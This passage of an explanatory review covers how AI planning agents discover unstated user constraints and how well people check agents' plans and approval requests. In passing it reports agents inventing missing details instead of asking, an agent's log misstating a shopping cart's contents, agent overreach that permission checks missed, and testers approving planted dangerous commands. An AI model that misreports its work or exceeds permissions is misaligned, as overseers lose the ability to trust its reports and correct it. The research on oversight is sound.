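| Targeted question | "Can everyone manage a steep path?" | A few seconds per question, which add up | Subjects the agent didn't think to ask about |
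| Proposed list | "I'm assuming five beds, a pub dinner on Saturday and home by six on Sunday. Is that right?" | Reading and correcting every entry | Constraints that aren't on the list |
| Draft plan | An itinerary with a cottage 60 steps below the car park | Reading a whole plan, perhaps several times | Constraints that the draft satisfies by luck, or breaks without showing it |

### Questions and lists

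*Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (2023) describes a model that writes each question after reading the user's earlier answers. It can write open questions, yes-or-no questions such as "Do you enjoy articles about health?", or examples for the user to label. Yes-or-no questions are easier to answer than open ones, but the model has to choose the subject.

A badly chosen question can also produce a false constraint. In *Agile Preference Models based on Soft Constraints*, Faltings, Pu and Zhang describe a traveller who needs to arrive by 3 p.m. The booking tool asks when he wants to leave. He assumes the trip takes five hours with a change of planes, so he answers 10 a.m. A new direct flight leaves at 12.30 and lands at 2.30, but the tool will not find it. The tool should have asked when he needed to arrive, because his departure time was a "means objective", a guess about how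 to reach his real goal.

A planner from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology lets the user correct a list of constraints. In Favier, La and colleagues' *An LLM-powered Collaborative Task Planning Framework* (2025), the user types a constraint in ordinary language, and a model splits it into simpler, more explicit ones and briefly explains its choices. The user can correct these in plain words. The model then writes them as code, and a different model translates the code back into English so that the user can check its meaning. A planning program produces a plan and a simulator animates it. The user can then add, delete or switch off constraints and try again.

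The list can help users fill in details that their wording left open, but it starts from a constraint they have already mentioned. The animation is more likely to prompt them to raise a new subject. VeriPlan and U-Define, discussed earlier, also let users state and correct rules. Favier and colleagues demonstrate their system without a user study. The system can only encode constraints about facts that the planning problem represents. If the problem doesn't track how tired a pilot is, for example, the user can't add a rule about rest.

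### Reacting to a draft

Boi Faltings, Pearl Pu and their colleagues built travel and housing tools around a method called example critiquing. Each tool shows the user several complete options, adds any objection to its list of preferences, and searches again. Faltings and colleagues observe that a traveller may not think to state a preference about where to change planes until he sees an itinerary that connects through an airport he dislikes.

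Viappiani, Faltings and Pu (2011), in *Preference-based Search using Example-Critiquing with Suggestions*, work through the case of a student looking for housing. These are four of the seven options:

| Option | Monthly rent (Swiss francs) | Type | Minutes to university | Furnished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 | Room | 17 | Yes |
| 3 | 600 | Apartment | 14 | No |
| 4 | 600 | Studio | 5 | No |
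| 7 | 800 | Apartment | 7 | No |

The student asks for the lowest rent. She also wants somewhere unfurnished and within ten minutes of the university, but hasn't said so. The tool shows option 1, and she objects to the furniture. It shows option 3, and she objects to the distance. It then shows option 4, which is the best choice for her.

This works because the tool stores every objection. A tool that searched only for something similar to the last option would go from option 3 to option 7, return to option 3 when she objected to the rent, and never reach the studio.

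The examples a planner shows also affect which constraints people mention. A shopper who asks for a cheap laptop and sees only 3 kg models may not think to ask for a lighter one. In *Designing Example-critiquing Interaction*, Faltings, Pu and colleagues therefore recommend also showing a light, more expensive model.

Viappiani and colleagues give a formula for choosing such suggestions. An option that loses to others on the stated preferences might become a sensible choice once the user states another. The estimated chance of that is

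$$1 - \prod_a (1 - P_a\,\delta_a)$$

where P_a is the chance that the user has an unstated preference about attribute a, and δ_a is the chance that such a preference would favour this option over all those currently ahead of it. For the studio, δ is 0.5 for type, 0.2 for distance and 0.5 for furniture. If every P_a is 0.5, the result is

$$1 - (0.75 \times 0.90 \times 0.75) \approx 0.49$$

This is the highest score among the seven options, so the tool would show the studio next to the cheapest room from the start.

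The researchers tested this with 40 people, mostly undergraduates, who searched 100 real listings and then read them all to find their true favourite. In the group that started without suggestions, 45% had found their favourite, rising to 80% after they used the version with suggestions. The other group started with suggestions and reached 72%, then fell to 67% without them, so practice alone doesn't explain the first group's improvement. *Evaluating Preference-Based Search Tools* (Viappiani, 2006) had earlier compared such a tool with ordinary search forms and reported almost three times the accuracy for slightly more effort.

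These are good results, but they come from catalogues that describe every option by the same few attributes. Viappiani and colleagues expect more thorough questioning to work better for very important decisions where people know their preferences well.

A written itinerary may also leave out the detail someone would object to. If Priya's draft says only "cottage by the beach", Tom has no reason to mention his knee. If it says "60 steps down from the car park", he probably will, provided the agent sends the draft to him as well as to Priya. If the first draft uses a cottage at street level, his knee won't come up, and a later switch to a cottage with steps could cause a problem.

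### When is a question worth the interruption?

Let p be the probability that the answer changes the plan, L the loss that the change avoids, and c the cost of the interruption. The agent should ask if

$$p \times L > c$$

Suppose that a quick message costs Priya the equivalent of £2 in time and attention. The other numbers are invented too.

| Question | p | L | p × L | Ask? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
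| Can everyone manage the steps to the cottage? | 0.05 | £400 for a non-refundable booking | £20 | Yes |
| Does anyone have to leave early on Sunday? | 0.15 | £40 for a new train ticket | £6 | Yes |
| Should the cottage supply towels? | 0.50 | £3 | £1.50 | No |

The question about the towels is the only one the agent shouldn't ask, even though it is least certain of the answer. If Priya is in a meeting and an interruption would cost her £10, the agent should wait to ask about Sunday but still ask about the steps. If the cottage offers free cancellation, L for the steps might fall to £20 and p × L to £1, so the agent could book first and mention the steps in its confirmation.

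The rule covers missing information, not the permission that Priya may still want to give for a £400 payment.

It also can't rank a constraint that nobody has thought of. An agent that doesn't know about Dan and Lucy's quarrel has no p or L to enter for it, so it effectively sets p to zero. The agent can still estimate the value of asking an open question. If one in five answers to "Is there anything else I should know?" changed earlier plans, and each change saved £50 on average, the question is worth £10. But somebody in the group still has to think of the quarrel when they read the question.

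### Search first, or ask?

An agent can sometimes find the answer in old emails or bookings. Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, model an agent that can search, ask or get on with other work. Suppose it has asked its question and has nothing else to do, but the person is busy. Another search is worthwhile if

$$q_k\left(h + \frac{w}{a}\right) > s$$

Here q_k is the chance that the next search succeeds after k failures, h is the cost of the time the person spends answering, w is the cost of each period of delay, a is the chance that the person is free in a given period, and s is the cost of a search.

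In their example, h and w are 1, a is 0.5 and s is 0.1, so a search needs at least a 3.3% chance of success. The records have a 60% chance of containing the answer, and each search has a 50% chance of finding it if it is there. The first search therefore has a 30% chance of success. After four failures, the next search has a 4.3% chance, and after five it has a 2.2% chance, so the agent should stop after the fifth.

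An agent with other work to do should sometimes ask sooner, because the person can answer while it works. Asking few questions therefore does not by itself show that an agent is good.

The calculation changes again when several agents share one person. In one of Wang and colleagues' examples, task A is urgent but its missing fact is probably in the records, while task B is less urgent and its fact probably isn't. The person should answer A first. But if a third task arrives that only the person can resolve, they should answer B first and let A's agent search the records, because the search will probably succeed and leave them free for the third task. In simulations, a policy that accounted for these interactions had an average modeled cost 18% to 31% lower than three standard rules for when to ask. Wang and colleagues assume that each agent knows what information it lacks.

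### KnowNo and the robot with two bowls

KnowNo, a 2023 system from Princeton and Google DeepMind, sets a target success rate instead of putting a price on each question. Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, used a statistical method called conformal prediction, which turns a model's unreliable confidence scores into a set of options that contains the right one at a chosen rate. It works in five steps:

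1. People label the correct next action in a set of example situations, typically 400.
2. For each situation, a language model writes four options, and the system adds a fifth, "an option not listed here". The model gives each one a probability.
3. The system finds a threshold that the correct option's probability reached in at least, say, 85% of the examples.
4. In a new situation, it keeps every option whose probability reaches the threshold.
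5. If exactly one option remains, the robot acts. Otherwise it asks a person to choose.

If ε is the error rate that the user will accept, the method guarantees that

$$P(\text{correct option is in the set}) \ge 1 - \epsilon$$

Suppose someone tells the robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave, and there is a plastic bowl and a metal one on the counter. If the threshold is 0.2 and the model gives the plastic bowl a probability of 0.55 and the metal one 0.35, both stay in the set and the robot asks which one to use. If the probabilities are 0.90 and 0.05, it picks up the plastic bowl without asking.

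In a test of sorting toy food by a simulated person's tastes, the robot completed 74% of the tasks, against a target of 75%. It completed 38% when it never asked for help. However, the robot that could ask needed help in 92% of the trials. A weaker model makes the robot ask more often. In a kitchen test, KnowNo needed help 67% of the time with Google's PaLM 2 and 86% with GPT-3.5, and the rate of correct plans was about the same.

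The guarantee holds on average across situations like the labelled ones, provided people answer correctly. The fifth option lets a person supply an action that the model didn't list, but only if the model gives that option enough probability to reach the threshold. If the people who labelled the examples overlooked a constraint, the threshold won't account for it.

*Probabilistically Correct Language-based Multi-Robot Planning using Conformal Prediction* (2024) extends the method to teams of robots. Each robot builds its own set of options, and an uncertain robot can ask another robot or a user for help. Wang and colleagues' later model also accounts for the demand on the person's time, which KnowNo reduces only indirectly by keeping the sets small.

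### AdaPlanBench: finding constraints by breaking them

In AdaPlanBench, Liu and colleagues' June 2026 test of household planning, the agent can discover a hidden constraint only by proposing a draft plan that breaks it.

To build the 307 tasks, the researchers had several models draft plans and then ruled out the tools in those plans. A plan to iron a suit, for instance, led to the constraints that no iron was available and that heat was a concern. The models then planned again under the new constraints, which gave the researchers more tools to rule out.

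During the test, language models judge which constraints each plan breaks, and a simulated user reports them. The agent revises its plan until the plan breaks no constraints, the agent runs out of turns, or two turns pass without uncovering anything new. To count as correct, the final plan must also score at least 4 out of 5 for feasible use of tools, physical plausibility, effectiveness and safety.

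At the middle level of difficulty, with about 41 constraints per task, the results were:

| Model | Correct | Final plan broke no constraint | World constraints uncovered per turn | User constraints uncovered per turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 67.75% | 89.58% | 1.19 | 3.27 |
| GPT-5-Mini | 61.89% | 85.34% | 1.32 | 3.39 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 43.32% | 90.23% | 0.76 | 2.44 |
| GPT-5-Nano | 42.35% | 67.75% | 1.09 | 2.47 |
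| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 35.53% | 76.97% | 0.98 | 2.66 |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 34.53% | 91.21% | 0.77 | 2.24 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 29.32% | 83.71% | 0.67 | 1.83 |
| Qwen3-32B | 17.92% | 80.13% | 0.61 | 2.08 |
| Qwen3-14B | 17.26% | 73.62% | 0.67 | 2.04 |
| Qwen3-8B | 14.38% | 82.35% | 0.61 | 1.89 |

Models whose proposals uncovered more constraints per turn were more accurate, with a correlation of 0.898 for world constraints and 0.919 for user constraints. Liu and colleagues suggest that the better models tried more varied plans after each objection. The study included only ten models, three of them from the GPT-5 family, so the correlations may just reflect general ability.

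Gemini-3.1-Pro's final plan broke none of the constraints in 91% of cases, but only 35% of its plans were correct, because many would not have done the job well.

When the researchers tested each kind of constraint separately, user constraints were harder than world constraints, and having both was hardest. One reason may be that a user's worry about heat rules out many tools, while a missing iron rules out only one.

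Forgetting constraints doesn't seem to have been the models' main problem. When the researchers attached every known constraint to each turn, accuracy rose by less than 3% for three of the four models tested, although the plans broke fewer constraints. Telling models which quality scores were too low raised accuracy by around 10%, but the revised plans often broke constraints that earlier versions had satisfied.

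The users in AdaPlanBench are simulated, so these results don't show how well the method works with people. GPT-5 needed about six drafts per task, and a real person might lose patience before then. The constraints came from tools that models had put in their own plans, which makes draft plans unusually good at exposing them. The test also includes no quarrel like Dan and Lucy's.

### What questions do to the people who answer them

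Studies with real users show that people like being asked questions, but that the questions also have a less obvious drawback. In *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), 180 people each used an assistant for three everyday decisions, such as choosing a smart lock or planning a night in New York. For half of the participants, the assistant first asked two questions about their preferences. Two of each person's three answers broke a stated requirement. For instance, a lock would take two weeks to arrive when the user needed it installed within one.

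| | No questions first | Two questions first |
|---|---|---|
| Average time spent reviewing an answer | 80.7 seconds | 55.0 seconds |
| Accepted a correct answer unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Accepted an answer that broke a requirement | 39% | 52% |

People who answered questions felt better understood and were more satisfied. They were also more willing to accept the assistant's answers, which is partly reasonable because the assistant had matched those answers to their preferences, while it used randomly chosen preferences for the other group.

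But that is probably only part of the explanation. In their requests for changes, people who answered questions mentioned 37% of the errors on subjects the questions hadn't covered, compared with 23% of the errors on subjects they had. Someone who has just discussed who will install the lock may assume that the assistant also got the installation date right.

This adds to c in the rule for asking. Suppose one plan in five contains such an error and accepting a faulty plan costs £200. If questions raise acceptance of faulty plans by 13 percentage points, the added cost is 0.2 × 0.13 × £200, or about £5, more than the £2 of Priya's time. An agent can avoid much of that cost by using software to check the stated requirements before showing her the plan.

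Programmers seem to tolerate many questions. *Training Proactive and Personalized LLM Agents* (2025) reports a study in which 33 people with programming experience gave coding agents a short request and then answered the agents' questions. An agent trained to be proactive had an ask rate of 98%, compared with 35% for the others. People rated its number of questions about right in 79% of cases, and often faulted GPT-5 for asking too few. They complained when the trained agent's questions were generic, or when it kept asking for details they couldn't supply.

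### How often do agents ask?

Older models rarely asked clarifying questions. In *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), the average score for asking them was 24.2%, and 12 older models scored under 10%. The newest models at the time, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, scored between 62% and 81%. *AgentAbstain* (2026) describes earlier tests in which agents tended to invent missing details instead of asking for them, and ten models asked too few questions, especially later in a conversation.

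The best data on deployed agents come from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which found that Claude Code, the company's coding agent, asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. According to the software company Cosmic, Claude Code asked for clarification in 16.4% of turns on the most complex tasks, while users interrupted it in 7.1%.

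These are the most common reasons for Claude Code to stop:

| Reason | Share of stops |
|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% |
| To request missing passwords or access | 12% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% |

Anthropic had Claude sort the reasons, and warns that the agent may ask unnecessary questions or stop at the wrong moments. The figures also come almost entirely from software work, where a user can test the result, while a travel agent's users can't try out the cottage before they pay for it.

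Claude Code's users volunteered a lot of information. Their most common reason for interrupting the agent, at 32%, was to correct it or add missing technical context. Many of them presumably recognised what they had left out only when they saw the agent's work, like the student who objected to the furniture.

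## How well do people check the plans and lists they are shown?

After asking its questions, an agent will usually show Priya a constraint list or a finished itinerary and wait for her approval. Her approval is useful only if she would have noticed a mistake. In most experiments, people miss many mistakes, especially when nothing on the screen looks wrong.

### Noticing what a list leaves out

In the best-known study of completeness checks, *Fault Trees*, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) showed people a diagram that sorted the reasons a car might fail to start into branches. One group saw the full tree, which had six named branches, such as the battery and the fuel system, with specific faults under each, and a seventh branch for all other problems. Two other groups saw trees with three of the six named branches removed.

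Everyone had to estimate how many of every 100 starting failures came from each branch. Anyone who noticed that the ignition system had gone should have moved its share to "all other problems". The same researchers give the results for college students in a later chapter, *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980):

| Branch | Full tree (93 people) | Without starting, ignition and mischief (29 people) | Without battery, fuel and engine (26 people) |
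|---|---|---|---|
| Battery | 26.4% | 43.2% | Cut |
| Starting system | 19.5% | Cut | 35.7% |
| Fuel system | 19.3% | 30.9% | Cut |
| Ignition system | 14.4% | Cut | 34.3% |
| Engine | 7.6% | 11.6% | Cut |
| Mischief | 5.1% | Cut | 7.3% |
| All other problems | 7.8% | 14.0% | 22.7% |
| *All other problems, with the full share of the cut branches* | | *46.8%* | *61.1%* |

People who saw the full tree assigned 39 percentage points to the branches missing from the first cut tree. People who saw that cut tree added only 6 of those points to "all other problems" and gave the rest to the branches they could see. The group that saw the other cut tree added 15 of 53 points to "all other problems". The instructions had warned everyone that the named categories probably didn't cover every possibility.

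In a second study, people who saw a cut tree also thought failures to start were less likely overall. If constraint lists work the same way, a list with gaps could make a plan look safer than a complete list would.

The researchers repeated the test with car mechanics who averaged about 15 years of experience. With the first cut tree, the mechanics' figure for "all other problems" should have risen from 6.0% to 44.1%, but it reached only 21.5%. Slovic and colleagues call the mechanics almost as insensitive as lay people. That seems a little harsh, since the mechanics made about 41% of the increase they should have and the students made 16%, though the two groups of mechanics had only 13 and 16 people. *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* (2000) also found that people who knew more about the subject were less biased but still didn't adjust fully.

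Later researchers found the same effect but disagreed about its cause. Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested three explanations. People may struggle to think of unlisted faults, file them under a branch that is still there, or trust that whoever drew the tree included the main ones.

*Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis* proposes instead that people start by giving every listed category an equal share and then adjust too little. An equal share is about 14% with seven categories and 25% with four. People who saw the full tree gave "all other problems" about 55% of an equal share. With four categories, the same proportion would give 13.6%, which is close to the first group's 14.0% but well below the second group's 22.7%. So equal shares probably explain only part of the result.

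Suppose an agent shows Priya a list under the headings "travel", "beds" and "meals", with a box at the bottom for anything else. The box serves the same purpose as "all other problems", and the experiment suggests she will put too little in it. A constraint that doesn't fit any of the headings, such as Tom's knee, is especially easy to miss.

Priya might do better than the students because they were estimating percentages and nobody asked them to name what was missing. She also knows her friends much better than most students know engines. But the mechanics knew engines very well and still put more than half of the missing share in the wrong place.

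### Checking a plan

He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025), in *Plan-Then-Execute*, gave 248 people six everyday tasks to complete with an agent that ran on GPT-3.5. The agent first wrote a plan in numbered steps, then turned each step into one action in a simulated environment. Some people could edit the plan, some could approve or correct each action, some could do both, and some could do neither. These are the shares of tasks with a correct final result:

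| Task | Agent's plan | Neither | Actions only | Plan only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two currency exchanges | Flawed | 0% | 0% | 10% | 13% |
| Paying off a credit card | Flawed | 78% | 72% | 66% | 75% |
| Booking a TV repair | Flawed | 44% | 42% | 36% | 52% |
| Setting weekday alarms | Correct | 95% | 89% | 75% | 82% |
| Booking a return flight | Correct | 98% | 91% | 92% | 90% |
| Planning a trip to Japan | Correct | 6% | 23% | 3% | 22% |
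| Average | | 54% | 53% | 47% | 56% |

People who could change both the plan and the actions did best on average, but their two-percentage-point lead over no involvement wasn't statistically significant.

Editing the plan helped with the currency exchanges. The agent's plan put two transactions into one step, but the agent could take only one action per step, so it always missed one of them. Splitting the step fixed this, though few people got the task right even when they could edit the plan.

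Edits lowered the success rate when the plan was already correct. In the alarm task, the success rate was 95% when people left everything to the agent and 75% when they could edit only the plan. Checking the agent's actions was most useful in the Japan trip task, where the agent often chose an itinerary that didn't match the request and an attentive user could reject it.

He and colleagues also asked people whether they trusted the plan to produce the right outcome. Among those who couldn't edit it, 79% to 97% trusted the flawed plans, depending on the task and group. Letting people edit the plan didn't make their trust match its quality any better, and it made the work more demanding and frustrating. The researchers suspect that the clear, logical layout made bad plans look trustworthy. One participant mostly left the plans alone because "they looked fine".

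GPT-3.5 is a very old model, and a current one would make fewer of these mistakes. More importantly, the tasks weren't the participants' own. Every requirement was in the written instructions, so nobody had private knowledge to contribute. The study therefore tested people on work that is mostly better left to software, and it is weak evidence of how well Priya would judge a plan for her own friends.

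*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) studied twelve employees of a large technology company who used Magentic-UI, a web browser agent, for three tasks at once and could step in at any point. The final result was wrong in one of nine attempts to put a pizza in an online cart, five of ten attempts to collect tuna recipes, and ten of twelve attempts to work out what a family would save with annual aquarium passes.

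In the failed pizza order, the agent's log listed three items in the cart, but the cart held only two. The participant read the log and believed it. A plan check that relies on the agent's own account can repeat the agent's mistake.

While the agent worked, the participants also changed their minds about what counted as a correct result, so a plan that satisfies the original constraint list can still disappoint the person who approved it.

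*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) compared how well people notice hidden and visible mistakes. Thirty-six people did Python programming tasks with an agent whose code was correct, failed the automatic checks, or contained a defect that the checks didn't detect. They readily identified the visible failures but often missed the hidden defects while feeling highly confident. Many of them did check the code, but with generic checks that couldn't expose the problem.

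In earlier interviews by Dissanayake and colleagues, one person recalled that a reference to a nonexistent article "snapped me out of it" and led them to check more carefully. When a plan or list leaves something out, the reader sees no such error to prompt that checking.

### Checking whether an entry is true

Checking is easier when the agent writes down its assumptions, because people can confirm or correct each one. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tried this in two more studies, each with 12 people who judged whether the agent had answered a question correctly.

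The first compared three ways of summarising the agent's work. People found the most errors with a summary of the task's specification, which they also liked best, and the fewest with a flowchart of the agent's process. When they accepted a wrong answer, they often said the process had seemed reasonable.

The researchers then built an interface that sets out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, and compared it with the original display. They report the results as Hedges' g, which is the difference between two averages measured in standard deviations:

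| Measure | Hedges' g | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Time to find errors | −0.65 | People found errors faster |
| Accuracy | 0.18 | No meaningful difference |
| Confidence in the agent when they missed an error | 0.85 | People were more confident that a wrong answer was right |

The g of 0.18 comes from 12 people, so the true effect on accuracy could easily be a useful gain or a small loss. The rise in confidence is more worrying, because someone who feels sure about an answer is less likely to check it again.

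Anyone could look up the answers to these questions. With a user constraint, one person may know the answer immediately while another has no way to tell. If the agent showed Samira the entry "no meat on the menu", she would probably correct it immediately, but the organiser might remember the vegetarian lunch and approve it. For this kind of truth check, who sees the list probably matters more than how the agent lays it out.

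### When the requests keep coming

Many agents ask for approval repeatedly as they work. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of its coding agent approve 97% of requests for permission to take an action but reject 39% of plans.

A high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. If 97 of every 100 requests are harmless, a perfect reviewer will approve 97. A test of attention has to include requests that people should reject.

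Anthropic had an outside firm recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding study and replace one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

This is the most direct evidence that attention falls with volume, but it has weaknesses. Anthropic didn't say in the announcement whether the dangerous request came at a random point, so the testers who had already answered 50 requests may have been hastier from the start. All the testers were also working in a test environment, where they had nothing of their own to lose. And Anthropic published the figures to justify a new default, in which an automated check, rather than the user, reviews the agent's actions. That check blocked 89% of the same commands. Still, these weaknesses probably don't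 explain most of the gap between 89% and 13.6%.

In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners likewise said they became less careful over time and clicked through familiar requests. But *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a study of developers who work with coding agents, treats the effect of volume as a hypothesis to test. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) warns that most experiments on oversight use artificial checking tasks, which is true of the fault trees and Anthropic's test.

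*Let the Agent Do It?* also points out that repeated approval may come from habit or fatigue rather than growing trust. If Priya approves ten hotels near a station without reading the details, any agent that learns from past behaviour may conclude that she likes to stay near stations and add a false constraint to every later plan.

Some requests for approval leave out information people need to judge them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents causing trouble with files. In 31 of them, the request showed the user a command but not what it would do to the files. A travel-booking agent makes the same mistake if it asks "Confirm hotel in Naples?" instead of "Confirm a non-refundable hotel in Naples, Florida?"

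### Which remedies have evidence behind them?

Some evidence supports asking people to review fewer items. If the catch rate really fell from 17% to 5%, people should catch more when they see fewer requests. But Anthropic's testers missed about five in six dangerous commands even early in a session, so reducing the number of requests won't be enough.

Having software review the routine items first worked much better in that test, at least for commands that are dangerous on any computer. However, *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) cites an earlier test in which automated permission systems missed some actions that went too far when the instructions were deliberately ambiguous. Nobody seems to have tested whether people check user constraints more carefully when software checks the rest.

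An agent can also ask for approval of the whole plan instead of every step. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) lists this among the ways existing systems reduce fatigue. The 39% rejection rate suggests that people engage with plans, but it doesn't show that they reject the right ones. Most people in He and colleagues' study trusted plans that were wrong.

**Asking a second person with different knowledge** is only a proposal so far, but Anthropic's results show why the different knowledge matters. The automated check let through 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, and the testers caught 6 of those. They would have caught about 16 if their catches had been independent of the software's. Adding the testers therefore raised the share of dangerous commands caught from 89.0% to only 89.6%.

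In general, if the first reviewer misses a share m₁ of the errors and the second misses a share m₂ of whatever the first one missed, then

$$\text{share of errors that both miss} = m_1 \times m_2$$

Suppose Priya misses 60% of the errors in her weekend plan. If a friend then checks it and misses 60% of the errors she left, 36% of the original errors remain. If the friend notices much the same things as Priya and misses 95% of the errors she left, 57% remain. Tom would be a good choice because he knows about his own knee. Each reviewer may count on the other to read the plan properly, so the agent should probably ask each friend about something specific.

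**Writing one's own list first** also seems untested for constraint lists. Priya would write down what matters before the model's headings can steer her. Dissanayake and colleagues describe earlier work on "cognitive forcing functions", which push people to think about a problem before or while they get help from an AI system, but that work wasn't about finding missing constraints.

The fault-tree research suggests keeping such a list short. In one experiment in *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, people asked for more reasons for a failure gave a smaller share to "all other problems" than those asked for fewer. The longer task felt harder, which apparently led them to believe that little was left to find. An agent that demands twelve constraints from Priya could convince her that nothing is missing, so asking for three may work better. The danger is probably smaller for people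 who know the subject well, because their estimates depended more on what they remembered than on how hard it was to remember.

Showing people the agent's assumptions is the remedy that has been tested most directly, and it made them faster but not more accurate. Showing only the assumptions that would most change the plan might help more, but this is only a proposal. An agent could rank its assumptions by p × L, the rule for deciding whether to ask a question, but it would have to estimate both numbers itself. If it is wrongly confident that everyone can manage 60 steps, it will rank that assumption at the bottom, where Priya is least likely to see it.

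**Making mistakes reversible** would mean that users don't have to catch every problem in advance. *From Delegation to Action Approval* proposes checkpoints that let users undo an agent's actions, but doesn't test them. An agent planning a weekend by the sea could book a cottage with free cancellation, but cancelling it wouldn't help Lucy if the agent had already told the others that she was pregnant.
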